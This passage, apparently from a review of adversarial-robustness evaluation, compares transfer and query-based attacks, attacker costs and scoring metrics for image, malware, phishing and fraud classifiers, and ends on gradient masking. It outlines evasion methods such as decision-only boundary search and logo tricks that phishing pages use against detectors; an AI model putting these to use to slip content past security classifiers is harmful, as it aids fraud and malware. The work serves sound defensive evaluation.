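The substitutes in these tests were ordinary models. When Djilani and colleagues added robust substitutes, the success rate of the BASES attack on Swin-L, a robust target, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. Against an ordinary target, robust substitutes lowered the attack's success rate from 81.08% to 17.94%. A transfer test of a robust model therefore needs robust substitutes, or the model will look safer than it is. Some researchers still use ordinary ones. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) attacks its adversarially trained networks with examples from a smaller, ordinarily trained network and presents the results as evidence of resistance to real black-box threats.

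Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (*Defense That Attacks*, 2025) trained 36 models and found that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained models transferred better to other models than those made on ordinary ones. RobustBlack found this advantage only against robust targets, so the effect may depend on which targets an evaluator chooses. Awad and colleagues want evaluations to measure how well a model's adversarial examples fool other models, because publishing a robust model may also give attackers a better substitute model for crafting attacks.

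Models with higher white-box scores did not always resist transfer attacks better. The model ranked second on RobustBench, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, had a robust accuracy of 58.50% under AutoAttack. Yet several transfer attacks succeeded against it more often than against models that scored between 25% and 38%. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network causes this weakness because it resembles the substitute models used to craft the attacks.

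### Attacks with few queries or only final decisions

An attacker who can query the target model learns from its outputs. Score-based attacks use the model's confidence scores, while decision-only attacks use just the predicted label. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) describes the procedure that most decision-only attacks share.

1. The attacker picks a direction in which a large enough change makes the model wrong, for example towards an image of another class.
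2. A binary search finds where the label changes. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change of label, and repeats. If the two ends are 64 units apart, six queries locate the boundary to within 1 unit.
3. The attacker tests a slightly different direction at the same distance. If the model is already wrong there, the boundary is closer in that direction.
4. The attacker moves to the better direction and repeats the process until the change fits the budget.

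A test with a query limit measures how far an outsider can get before reaching the limit. The original decision-only attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Debenedetti and colleagues reported the median number of queries that later attacks needed against an undefended ImageNet model, and the median number of "flagged" queries, which the model assigned to the class that the attacker wanted to escape.

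| Attack | Target distance | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | L2 of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | L-infinity of 8/255 | 328 | 244 |

Many deployed systems would not allow this many queries. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* cites a survey in which some deployed models accepted fewer than 1,000 queries, some fewer than 100, and most none. Of the attacks in this table, only RayS would usually finish within 1,000 queries.

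Researchers have also neglected some common kinds of access. Commercial services often return scores for only the few most likely classes, but Suya and colleagues found just one attack designed for this case. Their adaptation of Square Attack beat it, but mostly did worse than SignFlip, which ignores the scores and uses only the label. An attacker with extra information should never do worse than one without it, so the attacks that use these partial scores are probably far from the best possible. Suya and colleagues also found no attacks designed for someone with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's training data, although many real attackers are probably in this position.

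### Manual changes by people who know the field

Some attackers may not need an algorithm. Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples in real use, first by searching a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures. The search term "evasion" returned two reports, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then examined a security company's phishing detector, which combines several image classifiers that check logos, login forms and the general look of a page.

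In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain, for human analysts to check. Two of the researchers read about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be deliberate evasions. The other pages they read were unusual for different reasons, such as a new company logo.

The 100 pages relied on simple tricks. The attackers had altered the style of the company name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Other pages had a stretched logo, a different logo or none at all. The counts add up to 147, so many pages combined several tricks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites this study as showing that no attacker used a published attack. Apruzzese and colleagues are more careful, calling gradient methods unlikely but admitting that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page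 how the attacker made it.

The log also contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. It would omit a malicious page that the detector confidently classified as harmless, so the most successful attacks, whether manual or computed, may be missing. The study is good evidence that attackers use low-effort tricks, but it only weakly supports the claim that they use nothing else.

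A contest in 2020 showed how effective knowledge of the field can be. Entrants received 50 malicious Windows programs and had to alter them so that they evaded a set of detectors but still worked. The winners hid the malicious code inside other programs, and all 50 of their files evaded every detector, including one that had won the defence stage by stopping 77% of the malware that entrants submitted. An evaluation that includes experts measures whether a model withstands changes its designers did not think of, but the result is hard to repeat because it depends on who the experts are.

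### What an attack costs

The ranking in a similar 2021 contest depended on how the organisers measured attackers' effort. Entrants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code, without changing how the pages looked, so that seven detectors each gave every page a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages, and the organisers ranked them by number of queries.

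| Rank | Queries | Day of last submission | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 42 | 2 |
| 2 | 343 | 41 | Not reported |
| 3 | 608 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 9,982 | 42 | Not reported |

The winners used queries almost twice as efficiently as the third-placed entrant but needed much more time. The two winners took 42 days, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and took 12. The fourth team used the most queries but probably automated them, so it may have needed little human effort.

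Apruzzese and colleagues report an eightfold difference in time between first and third place, but 84 person-days is seven times 12. The organisers recorded only when teams submitted pages, so even the corrected ratio does not measure work. The winners first submitted on day 31 and said they had waited to see how others did. They had considered copying the detectors with many queries, but changed their plan when they saw how few the leader had used. The scoring rule therefore influenced which attack they chose.

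The winners used 288 fewer queries than the third-placed entrant. If this took only two extra days of work at 300 euros a day, each query would have to cost more than about 2 euros for the saving to be worthwhile. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, similarly argues that finding an adversarial example for malware is cheap compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern.

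Queries do not all cost the same either. If a social network flags an image as forbidden, the attacker may lose an account, whereas an accepted image costs almost nothing. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose the formula

cost = all queries × basic cost + flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged.

Suppose attack A sends 2,000 queries, 1,000 of them flagged, and attack B sends 500,600 queries, of which 600 are flagged. B is cheaper only if being flagged adds more than about 1,250 times the basic cost of a query. Since this ratio differs between applications, Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both counts. But in many of their own experiments, they set the basic cost to zero. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that this led to attacks with millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that so many unflagged queries can also be expensive.

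Attacks also rank differently when compared by running time. Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps, but a step takes longer in some attacks than in others. When Suya and colleagues gave each attack the same running time, some could run more steps and succeeded more often. Running time also depends on the target and on the quality of the code. *More Is Never Less* (2026) applies the white-box malware attack of Pierazzi and colleagues to a neural network that treats an app as a set of features. A naive version needs about 10¹² operations per step. Reusing earlier calculations reduces this to 10⁸, and for one variant of the network to 10⁶, the same as for a linear model.

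Evaluators also have to decide how to count preparation. If training a substitute model takes ten hours, the preparation time is ten hours per input for an attacker who alters one input, but 36 seconds per input for an attacker who alters 1,000. *S1-Evo* (2026) divides the preparation effort by the number of inputs and adds the effort of each attack.

Human effort is the hardest attack resource to measure. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating the time it takes to write an attack's code, for example from the dates of saved versions, and admit that this is imperfect. The estimate would also miss expertise, because an expert may need an hour for something that takes a beginner a month.

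### Attacks on systems with many parts

The model that researchers test is often only one part of the defence an attacker faces. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence against spam at Facebook. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as posting very quickly. Only the fourth examines the content, and the image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack are mostly used there. Blocked spammers typically cannot tell which layer stopped them, so they get much less information than researchers assume in query-based attacks.

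An attack can often fool the classifier but rarely get past the whole system. For example, if a spammer's attack fools the classifier 90% of the time but only 5% of the spammer's posts get past the system's other layers, 4.5% of the posts get through, assuming that the two rates are independent.

Eykholt and colleagues added a simple detector to an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The detector compares each query with the previous 50, because most query attacks send many nearly identical inputs. In 100 runs of each attack, it stopped PGD 93 times and Square Attack 87 times. Attackers who sent enough unrelated images between their real queries usually escaped detection, but they needed many more queries and had to guess how many past queries the detector checked. The detector also offers no protection against an attacker who prepares an example on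 a copy of the model or a substitute model and sends it once, so an evaluation of such a system needs both a query attack and a transfer attack.

A system can also fail when its model works correctly. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a study in which the attack exploited the software that shrinks images before they reach the model. The model correctly labelled the shrunken image, but that image no longer showed what the original did. Eykholt and colleagues recount a fraud in which criminals in China bypassed a phone's camera and fed artificial faces directly to a tax service's face recognition system. A model's robust accuracy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the security of the whole system.

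Testing a complete product avoids some of these problems. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving. Such a test includes everything between the sign and the system's output, including the camera. But if the attack fails, outsiders may not be able to tell which part stopped it.

### When a white-box worst case is enough

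Many researchers would reply that a white-box test already covers these weaker attackers. If no change within the budget can fool a model, it doesn't matter whether the attacker searches with gradients, queries or guesswork. This argument is sound, and weaker tests can mislead. The adversarially trained network of Eykholt and colleagues had 82.60% clean accuracy. It scored 81.32% under Square Attack but 51.59% under PGD, so a defender who ran only the black-box Square Attack would have greatly overestimated its robustness. Secrets can also leak. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, once exposed source code and security credentials on a misconfigured server, which could have let an attacker obtain details of its models.

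However, the argument holds only if the white-box attack finds the true worst case, and it may not. On the botnet data, a genetic search fooled networks that a gradient attack could not.

Even an exact measure of worst-case accuracy does not show which model is better against weaker attackers. Suppose model A has 50% robust accuracy in the worst case and 55% under transfer attacks, while model B has 45% and 70%. A is the better choice if attackers may obtain the model's parameters, and B is better if they can only craft attacks on substitute models.

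The argument fails altogether when real attackers make changes outside the assumed budget. Suppose a detector is proven to withstand any change of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel. If a phishing page has a black logo on a white background, shifting the logo by one pixel changes some pixels along its edge by 255 steps. The proof therefore gives no assurance about a shifted, cropped or stretched logo. Raising the budget to 255 would not help, because the attacker could then replace the whole image. The evaluator would have to define the allowed changes differently, for example as any crop that removes up to a fifth of the logo, and search for the worst case among those.

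Researchers also disagree about how much access to give the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues argue that evaluators are too generous to attacks and too strict with defences, because they expect an isolated model to withstand someone with unlimited access. In one of their examples, a published attack on a hospital's detector of improper access to patient records, even the limited-knowledge version assumed that a member of staff knew about 30% of a week's record requests, or nearly 25,000. They estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. They also note that all 31 evasion defences in a widely used IBM toolbox either change the model or filter its inputs, and suggest that the usual threat model discourages other kinds of protection.

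An anonymous reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper argued that it is reasonable to test a defence against attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to rely on a defence that works only because attackers do not know about it. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed, but added that journals and conferences should not reject a defence just because it assumes limited knowledge, if such attackers are likely in practice. A defender can at least enforce a limit on queries. A company that allows 100 queries per account could therefore limit the test to 100 queries for each account an attacker might plausibly open, while still assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works.

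## How the choice of metric changes the result

Two teams can run the same attack on the same model and publish different numbers because they calculate the score differently. They may count different inputs, choose different perturbation budgets, or average over random changes instead of searching for the worst one.

### Which inputs count

Suppose an evaluator tests a detector on 1,000 malicious inputs. Before the attack, the detector classifies 900 correctly and misses 100. The attack flips 300 of the 900 to "harmless", and the 100 misses stay wrong. Of the 300 flipped inputs, 100 break the application's feasibility rules, so a strict evaluator counts them as failed attacks.

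| Score | All 300 flips count | 100 infeasible flips rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, all inputs | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 700 / 1,000 = 70% |
| Robust accuracy, initially correct inputs only | 600 / 900 = 66.7% | 700 / 900 = 77.8% |
| Success rate, initially correct inputs only | 300 / 900 = 33.3% | 200 / 900 = 22.2% |
| Success rate, all inputs, earlier errors count | 400 / 1,000 = 40% | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |
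| Success rate, all inputs, earlier errors don't count | 300 / 1,000 = 30% | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |

A reported success rate of 30% could therefore come from either of two calculations. An evaluator who dropped the infeasible inputs instead of counting them as failures would get 200 / 800 = 25%.

Published papers on network traffic use several of these definitions. *Investigating Resistance of Deep Learning-based IDS against Adversaries using min-max Optimization* (2019) divides the number of altered samples classified as benign by the number of all attack samples, which gives 40% here. *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2020) divides by only the traffic that the detector originally caught, which gives 33.3%. *NetGuise* (2026) divides by the whole test set but counts invalid traffic as a failed attack, which gives 30% if the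 100 samples that the detector originally missed remain valid after the attack.

Robust accuracy has the same problem. Dyrmishi and colleagues define it as a share of the adversarial examples an attack generates, so an evaluator who attacks only correctly classified inputs will report 66.7% in the example. An evaluator who divides by the whole test set will report 60%.

The success rate over initially correct inputs is useful for comparing two attacks on one model, because the model's earlier errors don't affect it, but it is a poor way to compare models. If a second detector catches 600 of the 1,000 inputs before the attack and 480 afterwards, the success rate is only 20%, but it catches 120 fewer malicious inputs under attack than the first detector. Robust accuracy over all inputs ranks the two detectors correctly for someone choosing between them.

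### One name for several scores, and several names for one

In *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, a master's thesis that reviews 146 articles, Silva (2025) found that researchers also call the attack success rate the "fooling rate" or "evasion rate", and often write "accuracy" when they mean accuracy under attack. In the review, Silva defines the "misclassification rate" as 1 minus accuracy, but Silva's software calculates it as the share of predictions that change, whether or not they were originally correct.

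The difference matters because an attack can correct a mistake by accident. In one of Silva's examples, a model classifies three of five inputs correctly. The attack corrects one of the wrong predictions, so accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The share of changed predictions is 20%, so this measure registers the attack even though it improved accuracy.

The evasion increase rate, which a few of the papers on tabular data use, comes from Lin, Shi and Xue (2018), in *IDSGAN*, a study of attacks on intrusion detectors. They define it as

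evasion increase rate = 1 − (detection rate under attack / original detection rate).

For the detector above, this is 1 − 0.6 / 0.9 = 33.3%, the same as the success rate over initially correct inputs. The two are always equal if the attack never makes the detector catch an input it originally missed. Silva lists the same formula, applied to accuracy, as "attack deterioration".

The evasion increase rate measures the relative fall in a detector's detection rate, not the rise in evasion. When detection falls from 90% to 60%, the evasion increase rate is 33.3%, but the share of inputs that evade the detector quadruples from 10% to 40%, a rise of 30 percentage points. The rate also doesn't show how much protection remains, since a fall in detection from 30% to 20% gives the same 33.3%.

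Relative figures can make an improvement look much larger than absolute ones do. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) considers a second attack that raises the evasion rate from the first attack's 0.01 to 0.1, and describes this as an improvement of 9% over all samples or 900% over the first attack. Both are correct, but a reader who sees only "900%" may not realise that nine files in ten still fail to evade the detector.

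A paper can avoid most of these problems by reporting its raw counts: inputs tested, inputs classified correctly before the attack, inputs flipped by the attack, and flipped inputs that were infeasible. A reader can then calculate every figure in the table above.

### Rare classes

Fraud, malware and intrusions are usually a small part of the data, and the attacker alters only that part. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) gives this as its reason for mainly reporting recall, the share of malicious items that the detector catches. The attack doesn't change harmless traffic, so the number of false alarms stays the same.

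In a hypothetical set of 10,000 card payments, 100 are fraudulent. A detector catches 90 of the frauds and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 legitimate payments, a false alarm rate of 1%. The fraudsters then alter their payments, and 81 of the 90 frauds the detector used to catch get through.

| Metric | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.91% | 98.10% |
| Recall | 90% | 9% |
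| Precision | 47.6% | 8.3% |
| F1 score | 62.3% | 8.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 54.0% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.65 | 0.08 |

Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class. The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely predictions follow the true labels, on a scale from −1 to 1.

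Accuracy falls by only 0.81 percentage points although the detector has become almost useless.

Precision and F1 show the damage, but they also depend on how common fraud is in the test set. If the evaluator had kept only 100 of the legitimate payments, the same detector would have raised one false alarm instead of 99. The attack would have lowered its precision from 98.9% to 90%, which looks harmless. Researchers often rebalance their data this way, so precision and F1 scores from different datasets are rarely comparable. Recall, the false alarm rate and balanced accuracy do not depend on the mix of classes.

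Recall can be compared only at the same false alarm rate, as with anomaly detectors. A defence that raises recall under attack from 9% to 30% may be worthless if it also flags 990 legitimate customers instead of 99.

Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This area is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen malicious item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is useful for comparing how well two detectors rank items, but it includes performance at false alarm rates of 20% or 50%, which would be too high for a bank.

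### One budget or a curve

Ranking two models by robust accuracy at one perturbation budget can give the wrong order for an attacker with a different budget. Suppose model A has 70% robust accuracy at a small budget and 30% at a large one, while model B has 60% and 40%. Model A ranks higher in a paper that reports only the small budget, and model B in one that reports only the large budget.

The remedy is to plot robust accuracy for every budget. If d(x) is the smallest change that makes the model wrong on input x, and d(x) = 0 for inputs that it already gets wrong, then

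robust accuracy at budget ε = share of inputs with d(x) > ε.

Biggio and colleagues drew a similar curve in 2013, but the practice did not become standard. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing single-budget scores with such curves. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) looked at 22 papers from three leading machine learning conferences and found that 12 reported results for only one budget, five for a handful of budgets, and five for the whole range.

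They also showed that reversals happen with real models. The table gives the robust accuracy of four small networks on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, under L-infinity budgets. (Risse and colleagues reported error rates, which are 100% minus these figures.)

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
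| Wide margins with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training comes first at the smallest budget and last at the largest. All three budgets are within the range researchers normally use for these images. Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two sets of budgets with no budget in common, they can construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier wins at every budget in one set and loses at every budget in the other.

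A curve can also reveal a defence tuned to the attack budget used in the test. On two image datasets, Risse and colleagues found that the curve changed slope at about the budget used in training. Training may have pushed the model's boundaries just past that budget and little further. Measured only at that budget, such a model would look as good as one with a wide margin.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 30 published defences, ranking each model at ten budgets. Under the L2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two.

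Some of these changes in ranking are unsurprising. At a budget close to zero, models are ranked by clean accuracy, and at a very large budget they classify so few inputs correctly that small differences decide the order. In the L-infinity tests, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models that swapped places above the usual budget. Rankings at the usual L-infinity budget may therefore be more reliable for larger attacks than the overall figures suggest.

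Changing the norm had a larger effect. A CIFAR-10 model trained to resist L1 changes came first under L1 and third under both L0 and L2, but 16th of 20 under L-infinity. A curve allows comparison at every budget, but only for one norm, one dataset and attacks of similar strength.

### Minimum distance and the area under the curve

Researchers who want a single number without choosing a budget often report the median minimum distance. They find the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each input, then take the median. If inputs the model already gets wrong count as zero, the median is roughly the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%.

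The mean can give a different ranking. Here are the minimum distances for two models on the same five inputs. Both models get one of these inputs wrong before any attack.

| Model | Distances | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 2, 3, 4, 11 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 0, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 3 | 4 |

Model A has the higher mean because of one very robust input, but model B is harder to fool on two of the other four inputs and no easier to fool on the remaining two. At a budget of 3.5, B gets three of the five inputs right and A gets two.

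An evaluator can also calculate the median when an attack fails on some inputs, as long as it succeeds on more than half. A failed search gives no distance, so the evaluator would have to invent one to compute a mean. However, the median hides the most fragile inputs. A model with distances of 0, 0.1, 3, 4 and 5 has the same median as A, although an attacker can fool it on the second input with a change of only 0.1.

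Papers also differ on whether to include the initial errors, which have a distance of zero. Excluding A's zero raises its median from 3 to 3.5. Unless the evaluator uses an exact method, the distances are only upper bounds.

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index, which divides the area under a model's robust accuracy curve by the same area for an imaginary best model. For each input, this imaginary model has the largest minimum distance found among all the models tested.

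The area under the curve equals the mean minimum distance, because each of the n inputs adds 1/n to the curve's height from a budget of zero up to its own minimum distance. In the example, the imaginary best model has distances of 0, 3, 4, 4 and 11, with a mean of 4.4, so A scores 4 / 4.4 = 91% and B scores 3 / 4.4 = 68%. The index removes the need to choose a budget, but like the mean, it is sensitive to a few very robust inputs.

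Adding a stronger model to the comparison lowers every other model's index, because the imaginary best model improves. The existing models stay in the same order, since all their areas are divided by the same number. Their ranks are therefore more meaningful than their percentages, which cannot be compared with percentages from a different pool of models.

### Certified accuracy as a lower bound

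Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out every harmful change within the budget.

Of the 1,000 inputs in the earlier example, 600 survived the attack when every flip counted. If a verifier can prove that 450 of these are safe, the other 150 are undecided, because the attack did not fool the model on them but the verifier could not prove them safe. True robust accuracy is therefore between 45% and 60%.

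Reporting both bounds shows which comparisons are safe.

| Model | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| P | 45% | 60% |
| Q | 50% | 55% |
| R | 62% | 68% |

R is certainly more robust than P and Q, because its lower bound exceeds their upper bounds. P does better under attack and Q is proven robust on more inputs, but the two can't be ranked because their ranges overlap. True robust accuracy could be 58% for P and 51% for Q, or 46% for P and 54% for Q.

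A low certified accuracy may be due to the verifier rather than the model. For example, the fast method that Chen and colleagues developed for tree ensembles sometimes fails to certify a robust input. When papers use different verifiers, differences in their certified accuracy may therefore be partly due to the verifiers.

Randomised smoothing is one widely used way to obtain certificates for large networks. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability of at least p, which must exceed one half, no change with an L2 length below

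σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this radius is about 0.64. With p = 0.99, it is about 1.16. Since each input receives its own radius, the method produces a whole curve of certified accuracy. The certificate covers the voting procedure, not the original network, and because the evaluator estimates p from samples, there is a small chance that it is wrong.

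The two bounds apply to the same quantity only if both are computed for the same set of allowed changes. A certificate that covers every change within a norm budget remains valid for an attacker who must also obey feasibility rules, because that attacker has fewer options. An attack that breaks the rules does not give an upper bound for that attacker. In the example, the upper bound was 60% without the rules and 70% with them.

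Treating an upper bound on robustness as the true value can also lead to unjustified decisions. To save computing time, Scionis and colleagues suggest attacking a new defence with only 4,000 queries per input and rejecting it if its curve already lies below that of an established defence tested with 12,000. More queries can only lower the new defence's curve, so the established defence would still score higher if both received 12,000. This does not prove that the established defence is more robust, because a better attack might lower its curve further.

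### Random changes instead of the worst change

Robust accuracy treats an input as a failure if even one harmful change exists. Probabilistic robustness instead measures how likely the model is to stay correct when the change is random. For an input x with label y,

probabilistic robustness = probability that f(x + δ) = y,

where δ is drawn at random from the changes within some radius.

The earlier toy model is correct when −3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.15 is above zero. Projected gradient descent (PGD) fooled it on the input (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) within a budget of 0.03, so the input counts as a failure in robust accuracy. But if each number changes by a random amount between −0.03 and 0.03, with all amounts equally likely, only 1 change in 288 makes the model wrong, so its probabilistic robustness on this input is 99.65%.

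A high value of this kind is reassuring if the danger is sensor noise, but less so if an attacker can try repeatedly. An attacker who makes 1,000 random attempts at this input has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who follows the gradient needs two steps.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the first benchmark for probabilistic robustness. It covers 229 models with ten architectures, trained on seven image datasets. Some of the training methods aim at worst-case robustness and others at robustness to random changes. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent. AutoAttack is the same set of mostly white-box attacks as before, and the random changes are uniformly distributed. The two columns marked "all inputs" are recalculations.

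| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Random, radius 0.03 | Same, all inputs | Random, radius 0.12 | Same, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 0.00 | 97.64 | 92.6 | 47.07 | 44.6 |
| With random noise | 94.17 | 0.00 | 99.12 | 93.3 | 70.48 | 66.4 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 83.5 | 94.85 | 79.5 |
| AT-PR, a hybrid | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 86.1 | 95.46 | 82.4 |

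The two measures of robustness gave very different results for the standard network. AutoAttack fooled it on every image, but random changes of about the same size left 97.64% of its correct predictions unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free" and generally does so better than methods designed for that purpose. The conclusion depends partly on the denominator. They compute probabilistic robustness only over images that the model classified correctly to begin with, but accuracy under AutoAttack over all images. The recalculated columns multiply by clean accuracy to put everything on the same basis. (They leave out the few wrong predictions that noise happens to correct.)

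The order then reverses at a radius of 0.03. The standard network correctly classifies about 92.6% of noisy images and the adversarially trained one 83.5%, because the adversarially trained network makes many more mistakes on images without noise. At a radius of 0.12, adversarial training is well ahead on either measure. If nobody is attacking the system, someone worried about slight sensor noise would be better off with the standard network or the one trained on noise.

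The benchmark also reports the share of inputs whose probabilistic robustness reaches a chosen level. The toy input above passes at a level of 99% but fails at 99.9%. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier study's code appeared to include initially misclassified images in this share, and they removed them. They cite the view that a wrongly classified image should have a robustness of zero, but scoring an image as zero lowers the average, while removing it does not.

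Results also depend on the type of noise. At a radius setting of 0.12, the standard network's probabilistic robustness was 47.07% with uniform noise, 30.6% with Gaussian noise and 29.79% with Laplace noise, which produces more extreme values. Scores are therefore comparable only between models tested with the same noise and the same denominator. None of these scores can replace a worst-case test against a deliberate attacker.

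### Money lost

All the scores so far give every error the same weight. Suppose fraud detectors A and B each catch 100 fraudulent payments before an attack. After the attack, A misses 20 of them, worth $50 each, and B misses 5, worth $2,000 each. The attack success rate is 20% against A and 5% against B, but the missed payments total $1,000 for A and $10,000 for B.

The cost of the attack changes the picture again. Kireev and colleagues, who count an attack only if its gain minus its cost reaches a chosen margin, show that if altering a payment doesn't change what it is worth, this amounts to giving each input its own budget:

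budget for x = gain from x − required margin.

If attackers want a profit of at least $20, they will spend up to $30 to disguise a $50 payment and up to $1,980 to disguise a $2,000 one. If disguising a payment costs $40, none of the 20 attacks on model A is worthwhile, but all five on model B are.

Money lost is probably the most useful measure for a bank choosing between two detectors, since the bank can apply the same transactions and the same assumed costs to both. It is much less useful for comparing published papers, because the total depends on the size of the payments in the dataset, and a single large fraud can decide the ranking. Dividing the loss by the total value of the fraudulent payments helps with differences in scale, but not with different assumptions about what attackers pay. The attacker's gain can also differ from the defender's loss, for example if the bank pays for an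 investigation.

### Discounting distant examples

Some attacks on tabular data succeed only by producing records that look nothing like the originals. Silva built a testing tool called AURORA that reduces an attack's success rate when its examples are too far away. The tool measures how much each feature changed in the successful examples, takes the median for each feature, and adds up the medians to get a distance D. Invalid categories add a penalty. It then compares D with a threshold T, calculated from the dataset, and multiplies the success rate by a factor:

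- 1 if D is at most T
- 1 − 0.9 × (D − T) / T if D is between T and 2T
- T / (20 × (D − 1.5T)) if D is above 2T.

At twice the threshold, the factor is 0.1. (The thesis describes a floor near this value, but the formula keeps falling towards zero, and so do the results.)

Silva tested CatBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees, and a neural network on 100 records from a network intrusion dataset. Silva rescaled the data for the neural network, which needs features on a common scale, but kept the original values for CatBoost. The table shows the share of predictions changed by HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the model's decisions.

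| Model | Threshold | Distance | Changed predictions | After the discount | After repairing the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, original values | 1,277,308 | 802 | 76% | 76% | 5% |
| Neural network, rescaled values | 12.08 | 460 | 100% | 0.14% | 0% |

Before the discount, the neural network is easier to fool than CatBoost. After it, the network appears almost perfectly robust, while CatBoost's result is unchanged. The main reason is that some of the original features have very large values, which produce a threshold so high that even invalid records receive no discount. Silva acknowledges that the threshold was a key factor in the scores.

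The last column shows the attack's success after the tool replaced invalid categories with valid ones and, for CatBoost, rounded whole-number features. Most of that success disappeared for both models, so many of the 76 changed predictions that kept their full weight for CatBoost had depended on impossible values. Rejecting infeasible records deals with them more directly than discounting them by distance. Repairing them afterwards is not a strong test either, because an attack that obeyed the rules throughout its search might succeed more than 5% of the time.

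AURORA also averages its results over several attacks to give each model a score from 0 to 100. CatBoost scored 88 and the neural network 93. When the tool used only the most effective attack for each of its measures, the scores fell to 48 and 61. Every failed attack raises a model's average, including one called ZOO, which changed no predictions in these tests. An evaluator could therefore raise the average by adding more weak attacks.

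A discounted success rate can compare attacks on the same model and data if the threshold stays fixed, but not models whose data have different scales. It also combines the success rate and the discount into one number, though readers may want to know them separately. For example, an 80% success rate with a factor of 0.5 gives 40%, the same as a 40% success rate with no discount. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* avoids this by reporting recall under attack alongside the largest change to any one field, averaged over all malicious packets. *NetGuise* also gives separate figures for successful evasions, valid traffic, and the data and delay that the attack adds.

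## Weak attacks and overstated robustness

A defence can raise robust accuracy by removing adversarial examples or just by making them harder to find. Many published defences turned out to have only hidden the adversarial examples.

### How rounding hides adversarial examples

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Rounding the input is a simple way to cause it. The toy model from earlier computes s = −3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.15 and is correct when s is above zero. PGD fooled it on the input (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) with a budget of 0.03. Suppose a defender rounds each input value to two decimal places before it reaches the model.

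1. The attacker computes the gradient at (0.50, 0.20, 0.80). A tiny change, such as raising x₁ to 0.501, disappears in the rounding and leaves the score at 0.15. The same is true of x₂ and x₃, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0).
2. PGD follows the sign of the gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the input stays where it is.
3. After 20 steps, or 20,000, the input is still unchanged and the model is still correct. The evaluator records the input as robust.

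Yet the old adversarial example, (0.53, 0.17, 0.77), has only two decimal places, so rounding doesn't change it and the model still gets it wrong.

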